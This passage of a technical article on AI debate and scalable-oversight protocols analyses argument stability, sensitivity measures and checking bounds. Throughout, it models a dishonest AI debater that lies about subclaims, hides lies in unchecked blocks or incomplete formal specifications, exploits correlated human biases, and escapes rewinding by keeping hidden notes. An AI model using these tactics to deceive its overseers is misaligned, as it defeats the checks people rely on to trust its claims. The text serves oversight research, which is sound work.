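When x and y are 0 or 1, this returns one of the original answers. At the point (2, 3) it returns 2f₀₀ − 3f₀₁ − 4f₁₀ + 6f₁₁, which combines all four.

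The extension is highly redundant. Along any straight line, it is a polynomial of degree at most 2, so its values at three points on the line determine the rest. In a field with a million elements, about a million lines run through each point, and each line gives a separate way to work out the value there. Irving had this redundancy in mind when he said that algebraic rewriting could make any argument stable.

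But Alice also has to be able to answer the new subclaims. In the small example, she needs all four original answers to find the value at (2, 3). If each question has a 30-bit label, the value at a typical extra point is a weighted sum of about a billion answers. Alice might be able to answer any one question about a large program, but that doesn't mean she can compute this sum. Some of the questions may also be ones that nobody can answer, such as whether a certain range contains a factor of a huge number. The rewritten argument would then be stable, but Alice could not defend it.

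### Checking one prover with a few human answers

Chen and colleagues found two situations in which this kind of proof still works. They also leave out Bob, because they doubt that developers can rely on having two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. In their setting, a single AI system has to convince a judge that a long computation, such as checking every passage of a legal contract, ended in "yes". The computation includes many questions for a person.

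Their first result covers robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the human answers never changes its output. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation ends in "yes" if the recorded answers are used. This step requires no human judgment, because it takes the answers as given.
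4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a person whether the recorded answers are right.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the judge misses all the errors with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is never more than about 13.5%. If no more than a fraction ε are wrong, robustness ensures the output is still correct. With ε = 1%, the judge needs 200 human answers, whether the record contains ten thousand entries or ten million. This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but it requires longer messages, and more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

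The protocol relies on an argument's existing robustness and doesn't repair a fragile one. In the correct proof of 1,024 steps, one wrong answer changes the verdict, so ε has to be below 1/1,024. The judge would then need more than 2,000 random checks, about twice as many as it would take to read the whole proof.

Even for stable arguments, checking answers evenly can take a lot of work. Suppose an argument has six levels and each step is a majority vote with two thirds in favour. Changing about one in 47,000 (6^6) of the answers at the bottom can overturn the conclusion if the errors are in the right places. For a 13.5% chance of missing a false claim, Chen and colleagues' protocol would need about 93,000 checks. Li and colleagues' protocol would need about 8,200 debates, because Bob checks only subclaims that support Alice's answer at each level.

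The single prover also has to carry out the whole computation, whereas recursive debate explores one path at a time. The judge needs a description of the computation before the proof begins, while in a debate Alice can invent her decomposition as she goes along. Chen and colleagues list two open problems, which are how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to describe in advance and which realistic tasks are robust.

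Their other result allows fragile computations but restricts the black box, which must respond at every point of the field with answers that lie on a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes its questions in one polynomial, G, and the answers in another, F. The judge picks a random point u and makes a single query to check that F(u) is the black box's response to G(u). If even one recorded answer is wrong, the two values differ at nearly every point, so the check almost certainly exposes the error.

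Anyone can extend a database to a polynomial of this kind, so the method could verify claims about the contents of a large public dataset. Someone trustworthy would have to provide the value at the random point, which generally requires going through the whole dataset once. For human judgments, a person could not provide that value, because the random point almost never corresponds to a real question. The method could confirm that 66 of 99 entries in a database have the label "supports the claim", but not that those studies were sound.

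### Leaving the exact parts to a proof checker

Some steps don't need human judgment. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a million steps without any debate. The whole proof then becomes one subclaim in the larger argument, namely that Lean accepted it.

Formally proving some of the steps can make a mixed argument much more stable. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on a majority of 99 studies, of which 66 support it, and on 20 calculation steps that must all be right. Each necessary step adds 1 to ρ, so ρ is about 23.9. If Alice proves the calculations in Lean, they count as a single necessary step and ρ falls to about 4.9.

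Formal proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. AI models can now write formal proofs, which could lower the cost.

Alice might then be able to give a formal proof for the software change she defended at the start, instead of a thousand separate claims about functions. If the code were broken, obfuscation would not help her, because Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step even if neither debater knows where the fault is.

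But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Suppose Alice proves that her program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, as long as it runs a single thread. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or several threads running at once, and it doesn't show that the program does what its users want.

The claim that a software change is correct therefore needs at least two informal subclaims. The formal statement has to capture what people mean by "correct", and its assumptions have to hold where the software runs. In the dispute over the software library, a proof based on the documented behaviour would be valid but irrelevant if the production system used another version. These two subclaims and Lean's verdict form a conjunction of three, so ρ is 3 when all of them are true. That is much better than 1,000, but people still have to judge the two informal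 subclaims.

Mistakes in formal statements can be easy to miss. Someone might specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A dishonest Alice could deliberately leave out such a condition and give a valid proof of the incomplete specification.

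Specifications are often much shorter than the code they describe, which makes them easier to review. For a large system, though, formal proof can move the instability from the code to the specification, because the specification can itself be a long conjunction. If it has 200 requirements and an error in any one would make it wrong, the claim that the specification is right has ρ = 200 when it is true.

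Two teams can check a specification by writing it separately and using Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. But if both teams work from the same ambiguous request, they may misunderstand it in the same way, and the proof will show only that their versions are equivalent.

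## How can stability be measured in a probabilistic model?

The definition of ρ starts from a correct answer, true or false, for each subclaim. Someone assessing an argument usually has only probabilities for these answers, many of them far from both 0 and 1. Learning about one subclaim may also change the probability of another. Statisticians and engineers have several ways to measure how much a conclusion depends on uncertain inputs, but many of them change one input at a time, while ρ allows for errors in any combination.

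Most of these methods use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable also has a table of how likely its values are, given the values of the variables that directly influence it. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) uses a small network about a fire alarm. Its tables give a 1% chance of fire and a 2% chance that someone has tampered with the alarm. Fire usually causes smoke, and either fire or tampering can set off the alarm. The alarm makes people leave the building, and someone may report that they are leaving. To find the probability of a complete scenario, we multiply one entry from each table.

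### Changing one number

Suppose there is smoke but no report of people leaving, and we want the probability of a fire. We are unsure how often smoke appears without a fire, so we call that probability x. The evidence can arise in two ways:

- There is a fire (1%), it causes smoke (90%), and nobody reports people leaving (35.2%). The probability of all this is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.352, or about 0.00317.
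- There is no fire (99%), smoke appears anyway (x), and nobody reports people leaving (97.8%). The probability is 0.99 × 0.978 × x, or about 0.968x.

The probability of a fire is the first number as a share of the total:

P(fire | smoke, no report) = 0.00317/(0.968x + 0.00317).

With the table's value of 1% for x, this is 25%. It rises to 52% if x is 0.3% and falls to 14% if x is 2%.

For any conclusion and any single table entry x, the result has the same form, known as a sensitivity function:

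P(conclusion | evidence) = (αx + β)/(γx + δ).

Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, give the proof. A scenario's probability uses one entry from each table, so x or 1 − x appears in it at most once. Adding up scenarios therefore gives a linear function of x. The numerator adds up the scenarios that fit both the evidence and the conclusion, and the denominator adds up all those that fit the evidence. (If a variable has more than two values, its other entries have to shrink or grow in proportion as x changes.)

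Analysts often summarise the function by its slope at the current value of x. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* warns that the slope may be a poor guide to larger changes, because the function is often part of a hyperbola. In the fire example, lowering x from 1% to 0.3% raises the probability of fire to 52%, but the slope at 1% gives an estimate of only 38%.

### The importance of a component

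Reliability engineers ask a similar question about machines. They treat a system as a rule that says whether it works, given which components work. The most popular measure of a component's importance, according to *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016), is Birnbaum's:

importance of i = P[system works | i works] − P[system works | i fails].

If the components are independent, the system's reliability is a linear function of each component's reliability, and the importance is the slope.

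If a conclusion needs ten independent subclaims, each 90% likely, then each subclaim has an importance of 0.9^9, or 39%, which is the probability that the other nine are all true. If one subclaim drops to 50%, its own importance stays at 39% but that of each of the others falls to 22%, so the least likely subclaim is the best one to strengthen.

Birnbaum designed the measure mainly for coherent systems, in which repairing a component can never make the system fail. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) points out that a rule containing NOT breaks this condition. The measure can then mislead badly. For example, if the result is the parity of ten independent answers, each 50% likely to be true, then every answer has an importance of zero, because the other nine make the result 50% likely to be true whether that answer is true or false. Yet flipping any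 one answer always changes the result, and ρ is 10.

Dependence causes a different problem. Suppose three studies come from the same laboratory and are either all sound or all unsound. Knowing whether the first study is sound is then enough to know whether a majority are, so the formula gives that study an importance of 100%. But changing the answer for that study alone would never change the majority, because the other two still agree. The formula mixes the study's effect on the conclusion with the evidence it provides about the other two.

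### A bound that works for every network

Chan and Darwiche found a limit on the effect of a single entry that does not depend on the rest of the network. They measure change in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write O(x) for the odds of a table entry for a yes-or-no variable, O(y) for the odds of a conclusion given the evidence, and O′ for the odds after a change. Then

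|ln O′(y) − ln O(y)| ≤ |ln O′(x) − ln O(x)|.

So if the odds of the entry double, the odds of the conclusion can at most double or halve. For example, when someone reports people leaving but there is no smoke, the network gives tampering a probability of 50%. Raising the initial probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% nearly doubles its odds, and raises the 50% to 65%. The same change can only move the probability of fire from 2.9% to between 1.6% and 5.3%. In fact, it falls to 2.1%.

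There is no such limit when the change is measured in percentage points. Chan and Darwiche give an example with two independent variables, one true with a tiny probability and the other false with the same tiny probability. If we learn that the two have the same value, each is 50% likely to be true. But if we change the first variable's probability of being true from one in a million to zero, the 50% also drops to zero.

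The bound also shows when table entries need to be precise. Suppose a conclusion has a probability of 90% and we want it to stay between 85% and 95%. A table entry of 50% can safely move by 11 points in either direction. If the conclusion has a probability of 60% and must stay within five points of that, the same entry can safely move by only five points. Conclusions close to certainty are therefore hard to move. However, even a slight change to an entry close to 0 or 100% can have a large effect.

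To cover changes in several entries, Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use a distance between the old distribution P and the new one P′, taken over all complete scenarios ω:

D = ln max P′(ω)/P(ω) − ln min P′(ω)/P(ω).

The odds of any conclusion, given any evidence, then change by at most a factor of e^D. This limit holds however the variables depend on each other, but it can be very loose. For example, if a conclusion requires 20 independent steps to hold, and the probability of each falls from 95% to 94%, the distances add up to D = 3.86. The limit then allows the conclusion's odds to change by a factor of 47. Its probability was 36%, so the new value could be anywhere from 1% to 96% under this limit, although it is actually 29%.

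The distance is also infinite whenever a scenario's probability changes from zero to something positive, or the reverse. Lies about subclaims with definite answers always cause such a change. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false, he assigns a positive probability to scenarios whose probability should be zero. The Chan–Darwiche bound therefore sets no limit in the case that ρ covers.

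### Do imprecise probabilities matter in practice?

Large belief networks need many probabilities, and critics doubted that experts could supply them accurately enough. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues tested this on real networks for medical diagnosis in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996). Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues summarised the results and tried to explain them in a companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996).

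The three networks covered two, three and four liver and bile diseases, and the largest had 245 variables. The researchers added random noise to one kind of probability at a time: how often a disease causes a finding, how often a finding appears without any listed cause, or how common each disease is. Even the lowest of the three noise levels multiplied or divided a probability's odds by more than ten about a third of the time, which would move a probability of 80% above 97% or below 29%. The researchers generated test cases from a larger model and revealed the evidence in five stages, from the symptoms a patient mentions to the results of biopsies. Counting the noisy versions, they tested 273 networks in 291,200 runs.

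With all the evidence and no noise, the networks gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 97.8%. Noise lowered performance less than the researchers had expected, though performance fell sharply at the highest noise level for two of the three kinds of probability. Errors in how often diseases cause findings lowered it the most. Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and connections matters much more than putting precise numbers on them.

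Part of their explanation is that they scored the networks by an average. Suppose a disease is present in 70% of similar cases. One system always gives it a probability of 70%, while another gives it 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both give the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. (The paper prints 0.56 by mistake.) Yet a patient might receive quite different treatment depending on which answer the second system gave. The other part is that many diagnoses were already close to certain, which fits the later bound by Chan and Darwiche.

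Kjærulff and van der Gaag objected that inaccurate numbers affect how much the diagnoses vary, which the average hides. They did not consider the experiments decisive, and cited a 1999 study with real patient data that found high sensitivity. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argued that differences found with this kind of noise may be valid only when the noisy values cluster around a single peak. At all three noise levels Henrion and colleagues used, most of the noisy values were close to 0 or 100%, forming two peaks.

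Henrion and colleagues cautioned that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive, and that they had not tested systematic human biases. They also added noise to each entry independently, whereas a dishonest Bob coordinates his errors, so the experiments are better evidence about tolerance of random errors than about ρ.

### Intervals in place of single numbers

A credal network is a Bayesian network whose tables contain sets of possible probabilities, often intervals. It gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of the conclusion, which are the most extreme values that any choice of probabilities from those sets would produce. *Interval Estimation for Conditional Failure Rates of Transmission Lines with Limited Samples* (2016) applies this to power lines, where engineers may have too few recorded failures to justify a single estimate.

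In the fire example, suppose smoke appears without a fire between 0.3% and 2% of the time. The probability of fire is then between 14% and 52%. If the initial chance of fire could also be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the range widens to between 8% and 69%. Unlike a sensitivity function, a credal network accounts for the worst combination of both numbers.

Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* that finding this combination is NP-hard even in simple tree-shaped networks whose variables have three values. Their result applies under strong independence, the usual assumption that every permitted distribution obeys the independence relations in the diagram. They also discuss a different notion of independence that allows fast calculation in trees, but probably not in more complicated networks. Another option is to accept bounds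 that may be too wide. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) passes intervals along a chain one variable at a time and slightly widens any that don't fit the method.

Strong independence also rules out Bob's main tactic, which is to spread the blame evenly over many subclaims. Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims that are independent in the diagram, and each has a probability between 90% and 100%. The credal network's lower bound for the conclusion is 0.9^10, or about 35%. But if exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then the conclusion is certainly false even though every subclaim is still 90% likely.

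To allow for this, we can keep the intervals and drop the diagram. We then find the lowest and highest probability of the conclusion across all joint distributions that give each subclaim a marginal probability within its interval. This is a linear program with one unknown for each combination of answers to the subclaims. Suppose the conclusion holds exactly when at least two of three studies are sound, and each study has a 70% to 80% chance of being sound. If the studies are independent, the conclusion has a probability between 78% and 90%. If they can depend on each other in any way, the range is 55% to 100%.

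When the correct answers are definite and each may be wrong with a small probability ε, this linear program is the one behind ρ.

### Why testing one subclaim at a time is not enough

The fire alarm network shows how testing entries one at a time can miss a result's dependence on a table. Given smoke and people leaving, the probability of tampering is 2.87%. Chan and Darwiche used their software to find which changes would lower it to 1%. No change to a single entry in the alarm's table could do so, but changing several of its entries together could.

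A close vote has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose a conclusion holds when a majority of its 99 subclaims are true, and 52 are. Dropping any one leaves 51, which is still a majority, so every single-subclaim test shows no effect. The sensitivity functions are flat and each subclaim has an importance of zero. Testing pairs also shows no effect, because 50 is still a majority. Yet dropping any three of the 52 overturns the conclusion, and there are 22,100 ways to choose them. By the formula for counting rules, ρ is 52/3, or about 17. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong 17% of the time.

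Testing one subclaim at a time is more useful when the probabilities are middling. Suppose each of 99 subclaims is independently 52.5% likely to be true, which makes a majority 69% likely to be true. Lowering one subclaim's probability by five percentage points reduces the majority's probability by only about a third of a point, but lowering all 99 reduces it to 31%. Adding up the 99 single effects predicts a fall of 35 points, close to the actual 38. An analyst who looked only at the largest single effect would think the conclusion was safe. When the answers are definite, all the single effects are zero, so adding them up doesn't help.

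Middling probabilities also make ρ uncertain, because ρ depends on how many subclaims are true. In this example, there is about a 14% chance that 49 or 50 subclaims are true, in which case ρ is 50.

### Costs and assumptions

| Method | What it changes | Computing cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity function | One table entry | Three passes through the network for all entries | The diagram and all other entries are right |
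| Birnbaum importance | One component | Similar to sensitivity functions | Components are independent |
| Chan–Darwiche bound | One entry, or a whole distribution | Almost none for one entry | No scenario's probability changes to or from zero |
| Credal network | All entries, within their intervals | NP-hard even for some trees | The diagram's independence relations hold |
| ρ | Any combination of answers | Up to 2^q blocks, but a short formula for counting rules | Each subclaim has a definite correct answer |

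The three passes come from a method by Kjærulff and van der Gaag. Earlier methods needed about three evaluations of the network for every entry. Each pass can still be slow if the network has many interlocking connections. Studying several entries together is much harder, because with n entries the numerator and denominator of the sensitivity function can each have 2^n coefficients, or about a million each for 20 entries.

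ρ assumes that the aggregator returns true or false, but a conclusion can also be a probability. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), a quantum computing paper, defines fractional block sensitivity for rules whose output is any number from 0 to 1. This measure weights each block in proportion to how far flipping it moves the output. If the output is the share of studies that support a claim, this version of ρ is 1, whether the share is 52 of 99 or 98 of 99. If the output instead jumps from 0 to 1 at a majority, ρ is 17 when 52 of the 99 studies support the claim.

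Among the established tools, credal networks come closest to ρ because their bounds come from the worst combination of inputs. They cover correlated errors only if the diagram includes whatever connects the errors. An analyst who suspects that several studies share a fault, such as a miscalibrated instrument, can add the fault as a variable with its own interval. But Bob can correlate his errors in ways that match no fault the analyst has thought of, and ρ covers those correlations too.

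## Can a judge or a protocol check that an argument is stable?

A step's ρ depends on the correct answers to its subclaims, and people wouldn't need a debate if they already knew those. To check stability without them, the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues calculates ρ at the answers Alice gives, whether or not they are correct. She has to state them openly, so anyone who knows the aggregator can do the calculation without knowing the subject.

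If Alice is honest, her answers are correct and the calculation gives the true ρ. If she lies, it may give a different number, but faking stability requires more lies than faking the claim alone. Suppose only 49 of 99 studies support a claim and Alice says that a majority do. The smallest lie is that 50 support it, but then ρ is 50. If the limit on ρ is 4, she has to say that at least 66 studies support the claim, so she has to lie about at least 17 of them.

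### The protocol

Both sides agree beforehand on an aggregator, a number of levels d and a limit ρ. Alice says whether the opening claim is true. Each level then has three steps.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims and commits to an answer, true or false, for every one. The aggregator must turn these into the answer she has already given for the current claim. If it doesn't, she loses.
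2. Bob calculates the step's fractional block sensitivity, which is its smallest possible ρ, at Alice's answers. He does this by solving the dual program, which gives each subclaim a weight. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

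After d levels, a person answers the final question. Alice wins if that answer matches hers.

### Why Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she passes both checks. Then at least one of her subclaim answers must be wrong, because the aggregator turns correct subclaim answers into the correct answer to the claim. As explained earlier, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so if Bob chooses a subclaim by the dual weights, he picks one she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

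If he does, Alice starts the next level with a wrong answer to defend, and the same reasoning applies. The probability that she either fails a check along the way or reaches the final question with a wrong answer is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ (d times) = ρ^(−d).

The bound of 1/ρ holds at each level whatever happened before, so Alice can't escape it by adapting her lies to Bob's choices or by using more computing power.

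With ρ = 4, 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. A single debate ends at one of these questions and catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 64. If the human answers are right, an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. Repeating the debate 191 times gives at least a 95% chance of catching a false claim and requires 191 final human answers, about one for every 5,000 questions in the tree.

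Bob needs no knowledge of the subject to achieve this. Under the current rules, a program that solves the dual and draws random numbers could replace him. If Bob can recognise some of the lies, he could do better by choosing them directly.

### What improves on the 2025 protocol

The new protocol's guarantee holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both players (the best choice whatever the other player does). Training therefore no longer has to keep adapting Bob to Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable, although their paper is purely theoretical.

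Bob's task is also much easier with wide decompositions. For 99 subclaims, he needs only 99 weights instead of a probability for every combination of answers. For a majority vote, he can give the same weight to every study that Alice counts in her favour.

The new protocol can't help with unstable arguments either. If exactly 50 of 99 studies support a claim, an honest Alice fails the check and loses at once. If she exaggerates and says 66, she passes, but 16 of the 66 are lies and Bob has a 24% chance of picking one. If only 49 studies supported the claim, it would be false, but the same exaggeration would give Bob nearly the same chance, 26%. Losing on stability is therefore not evidence that a claim is false, and a judge who treats it as evidence will reject many true claims.

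### Could another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also proved the lower bound described earlier. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human answers to be right 90% of the time. Their proof uses two cases that the checker struggles to tell apart.

The proof starts with a set of human answers that makes the opening claim true, and a checker who asks at most m questions. The whole tree can be treated as one large rule applied to the bottom questions. Its sensitivity is at least ρ^d, because a sensitive block at one level can be combined with sensitive blocks beneath each of its members. If we pick one of the tree's sensitive blocks at random, in proportion to the best block weights, any particular question belongs to it with probability at most 1/ρ^d. The checker therefore asks at most m/ρ^d questions from it on average, and at least one block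 must be at or below this average.

If we change the human answers to the questions in that block and leave all the others alone, the opening claim becomes false. The checker can detect this only if it asks one of the changed questions, which happens with probability at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right 90% of the time accepts the true claim at least 90% of the time and the false one at most 10% of the time. These rates differ by at least 0.8, so m/ρ^d must be at least 0.8.

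With ρ = 4 and three levels, any checker needs at least 52 human answers. Repeating Li and colleagues' debate until it catches 90% of false claims takes 147 answers, so no other checker could use fewer than about a third as many. If every step is a conjunction of 99 true subclaims, the lower bound is about 776,000 of 970,299 answers. A protocol that accepted such conjunctions would therefore have to check most of the tree, which makes stability close to necessary in this framework.

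The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, so answers to some questions reveal nothing about the others, and that all the questions at the bottom are different. If ten necessary subclaims all come down to which version of a library a server is running, one answer settles them all. Alice can merge such repeats into a single subclaim, which also lowers ρ.

The bound also applies to checking a particular tree, and there may be a quicker way to answer the question. For example, a fast primality test can show that a number is prime without searching every interval for a factor, which would be hopelessly slow.

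Finally, the bound covers Bob's questions and the judge's together. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge's share can be tiny. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out the value of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more to check it. But Bob must have unlimited computing power and always find the faulty gate. Whether the judge's share can stay this small with realistic debaters is an open question.

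### Errors the check does not cover

The guarantee holds however Alice's lies are related. If 17 of her 66 studies come from one laboratory and share a flaw, Bob is as likely to pick a flawed study as he would be if the 17 flaws were unrelated. If all 66 share a flaw, a checker who can recognise it will find it in whichever study Bob picks. Checking more studies won't help if the checker can't recognise the flaw.

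The proof also assumes that the aggregator is right for the claim. Suppose Alice defends the claim that a drug is safe by saying that most studies found no serious side effects. This may be true and very stable, but the drug may still be unsafe if all the studies were too short to detect the main danger. Bob would find no false subclaim. Li and colleagues require people to be able to verify easily that a decomposition settles the claim, and they let the aggregator reject decompositions that are hard to verify. If a person does this verification, a three-level debate needs three such judgments as well as the final answer.

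Alice could instead add a subclaim saying that the other subclaims settle the question. This subclaim is a necessary condition, so it adds 1 to ρ. Raising ρ from 4 to 5 at three levels lowers the chance of catching a false claim from 1 in 64 to 1 in 125. But somebody still has to judge the new subclaim, or the parts Alice breaks it into.

### When the human answers are wrong

In the formal model, the correct answer to a bottom question is whatever the human-judgment oracle returns. The theorem therefore guarantees, at best, the conclusion that people would reach if they answered every question in the tree. Suppose every true claim in the three-level tree has exactly 66 true subclaims out of 99. To overturn the conclusion, people would have to get at least 17³ = 4,913 bottom questions wrong, which is about 0.5% of them, and those errors would have to be concentrated under particular claims.

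A much smaller number of errors can spoil the test of Alice's honesty. Suppose people get 1% of the bottom questions wrong and Alice can't predict which. If the errors are spread evenly, an honest Alice loses about 1% of her debates, so a single loss no longer proves that she lied. With three levels, a dishonest Alice might lose as few as 1.6% of hers, which is hard to tell apart from 1%. With six levels, that minimum drops to 1 in 4,096, far below the honest Alice's loss rate. The test can reliably tell the two apart only if people's error rate is well below ρ^(−d).

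A dishonest Bob could make things worse by ignoring the weights and choosing questions that people get wrong. The judge can prevent this by drawing the random numbers, since anyone can calculate the weights.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that people's biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. It lists as an open problem whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit these biases.

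One proposed remedy would let Bob overrule the human on a small fraction of questions, using a rule he fixes in advance. Alice could then win only with an argument that holds up whichever small fraction of the human's answers is wrong. It is hard to decide which set of questions this fraction should be measured over, because people may make few mistakes on ordinary questions but many on the strange ones that trained debaters learn to raise.

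Some questions may have no agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most oversight protocols assume one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly, but that experts are likely to disagree about some parts. Breaking the task up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

Wrong verdicts can also have a disproportionate effect on training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who must learn what the judge accepts from its verdicts alone. They constructed cases in which the best learner makes at most D mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force on the order of D × k mistakes. With D = 10, for example, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to around 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each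 guess, the number of mistakes grows roughly in line with the number of wrong answers it is shown. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm in many debates.

### When Bob cannot calculate ρ

The dual program has one constraint for every sensitive block. With ten subclaims there are at most 1,023 blocks, but with 99 there could be about 6 × 10²⁹. Counting rules such as majority have a short formula, so this is mainly a problem for wide, irregular aggregators. An example is one that weighs 99 kinds of evidence differently and makes exceptions for many combinations.

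Proving that an argument is unstable is easier than proving that it is stable. Bob can prove instability by listing sensitive blocks with permitted weights that add up to more than the limit. By a general theorem about linear programs, he never needs more than q blocks. Finding them may be hard, but the judge can easily check each one by changing the answers in it and rerunning the aggregator.

To show that an argument is stable, Alice would have to give weights for the subclaims and rule out every sensitive block with a total weight below 1. There may be no quick way to do that for an irregular rule. The judge could hold a small separate dispute in which Alice proposes weights and Bob looks for such a block, but if Bob overlooks one, Alice can hide her lies in it. Suppose an argument needs a majority of studies and needs them to concern the right patients. If all the weight is on the studies,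 Alice can lie about the patients and Bob will never catch her.

Bob doesn't need the best weights, because any permitted weights that add up to T give him at least a 1/T chance of picking a lie. He is always permitted to give each of the q subclaims a weight of 1, which means choosing evenly among them, with at least a 1/q chance of picking a lie. This fallback is safe, but it loses the advantage of a stable argument.

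### The cost of one sensitive level

According to UK AISI, most computations in practice will include at least one unstable point. Its example is a debater who first elaborates the problem and then presents several pieces of evidence. If the elaboration is wrong, the evidence may be worthless.

Li and colleagues set the same limit for every level, and their paper doesn't work out what happens when only one level is sensitive. But the result follows from their proof, which treats each level separately. If the sensitivities at Alice's answers are at most ρ₁, …, ρ_d at the different levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least

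1/(ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_d).

One sensitive level therefore multiplies the number of debates by the ratio of its ρ to the usual ρ. The table is for three levels, two of which have ρ = 4.

| Remaining level | Its ρ | Chance of catching a false claim | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subclaims, both necessary | 2 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| Majority with two thirds in favour | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
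| Ten subclaims, all necessary | 10 | 1 in 160 | 478 |
| Majority with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 in 800 | 2,396 |
| 99 subclaims, all necessary | 99 | 1 in 1,584 | 4,744 |

Even the last row is manageable compared with a tree whose three levels are all conjunctions of 99, which would need about 2.9 million debates. But the protocol has to set a separate limit for each level. If it instead raised the single limit to 99 to allow for one sensitive step, Alice could make every step that sensitive, and the guaranteed chance would fall to 1 in 970,299.

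Nobody has to know in advance where the sensitive step will come. The rules could give Alice a budget for the whole debate, such as 160, and divide it by the ρ of each step she takes. She loses if the budget falls below 1. She could then use a conjunction of ten at any one level and two-thirds majorities at the other two, and Bob would still catch a false claim in at least one of every 160 debates on average. The lower bound also extends to a product of different sensitivities, so no checker that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better.

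Prover-estimator debate could make a similar saving if everyone knew beforehand which level was sensitive. The weight of the rewards would grow by a factor of ρ at that level and by a factor of 4 at each of the others. With six levels, one of which has ρ = 51, a correct answer would earn about 1/209,000, over four million times what it would earn if ρ were 51 at every level.

By this measure, UK AISI's example adds few debates. Alice needs two subclaims, one that her elaboration matches the original question and another that the elaborated claim is true. Both are necessary, so ρ is 2 and an extra level of this form only doubles the number of debates. The agenda uses the June 2025 definition of stability, which excluded even this small conjunction. An elaboration adds many more debates when it has many necessary parts of its own, as a software specification with 200 requirements does.

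Somebody also has to be able to tell whether the elaboration is right. UK AISI notes that the theorems for prover-estimator debate assume everyone knows which parts of a computation are unstable, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than intentional ones. If Alice accidentally chooses a bad elaboration on one question in 100, she loses about 1% of her accuracy, but if she is dishonest, she can look for a misleading elaboration on every question. UK AISI asks for a proof that a protocol can prevent intentional mistakes with less stability than it would need to prevent all mistakes.

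### Beyond the black box

Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the assumption that human judgment is a black box. They don't expect anyone to drop the assumption entirely, but they leave open whether relaxing it partly would help. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits of her computing power. Chen and colleagues' result for low-degree polynomials is one example of how extra structure can help.

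Another approach uses the judge's control over Alice. Because Alice is an AI model, the judge can save its state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask something else. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check a single prover without assuming that any debater is truthful. The prover works out a long record of its computation, including the claimed human answers, but doesn't send it. Each time the judge wants to read part of the record, it rewinds the prover to just after it completed the record. The prover then has no memory of the judge's other questions, so it can't adjust its reply to fit them.

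In an experiment with an image classifier as the black box, the judge made a median of about 76 queries, even when the computation involved up to 67 million. Rewinding fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. The method also works only for computations whose output survives errors in a small fraction of the black box's answers, so it reduces the work of checking stable computations but doesn't remove the need for stability.

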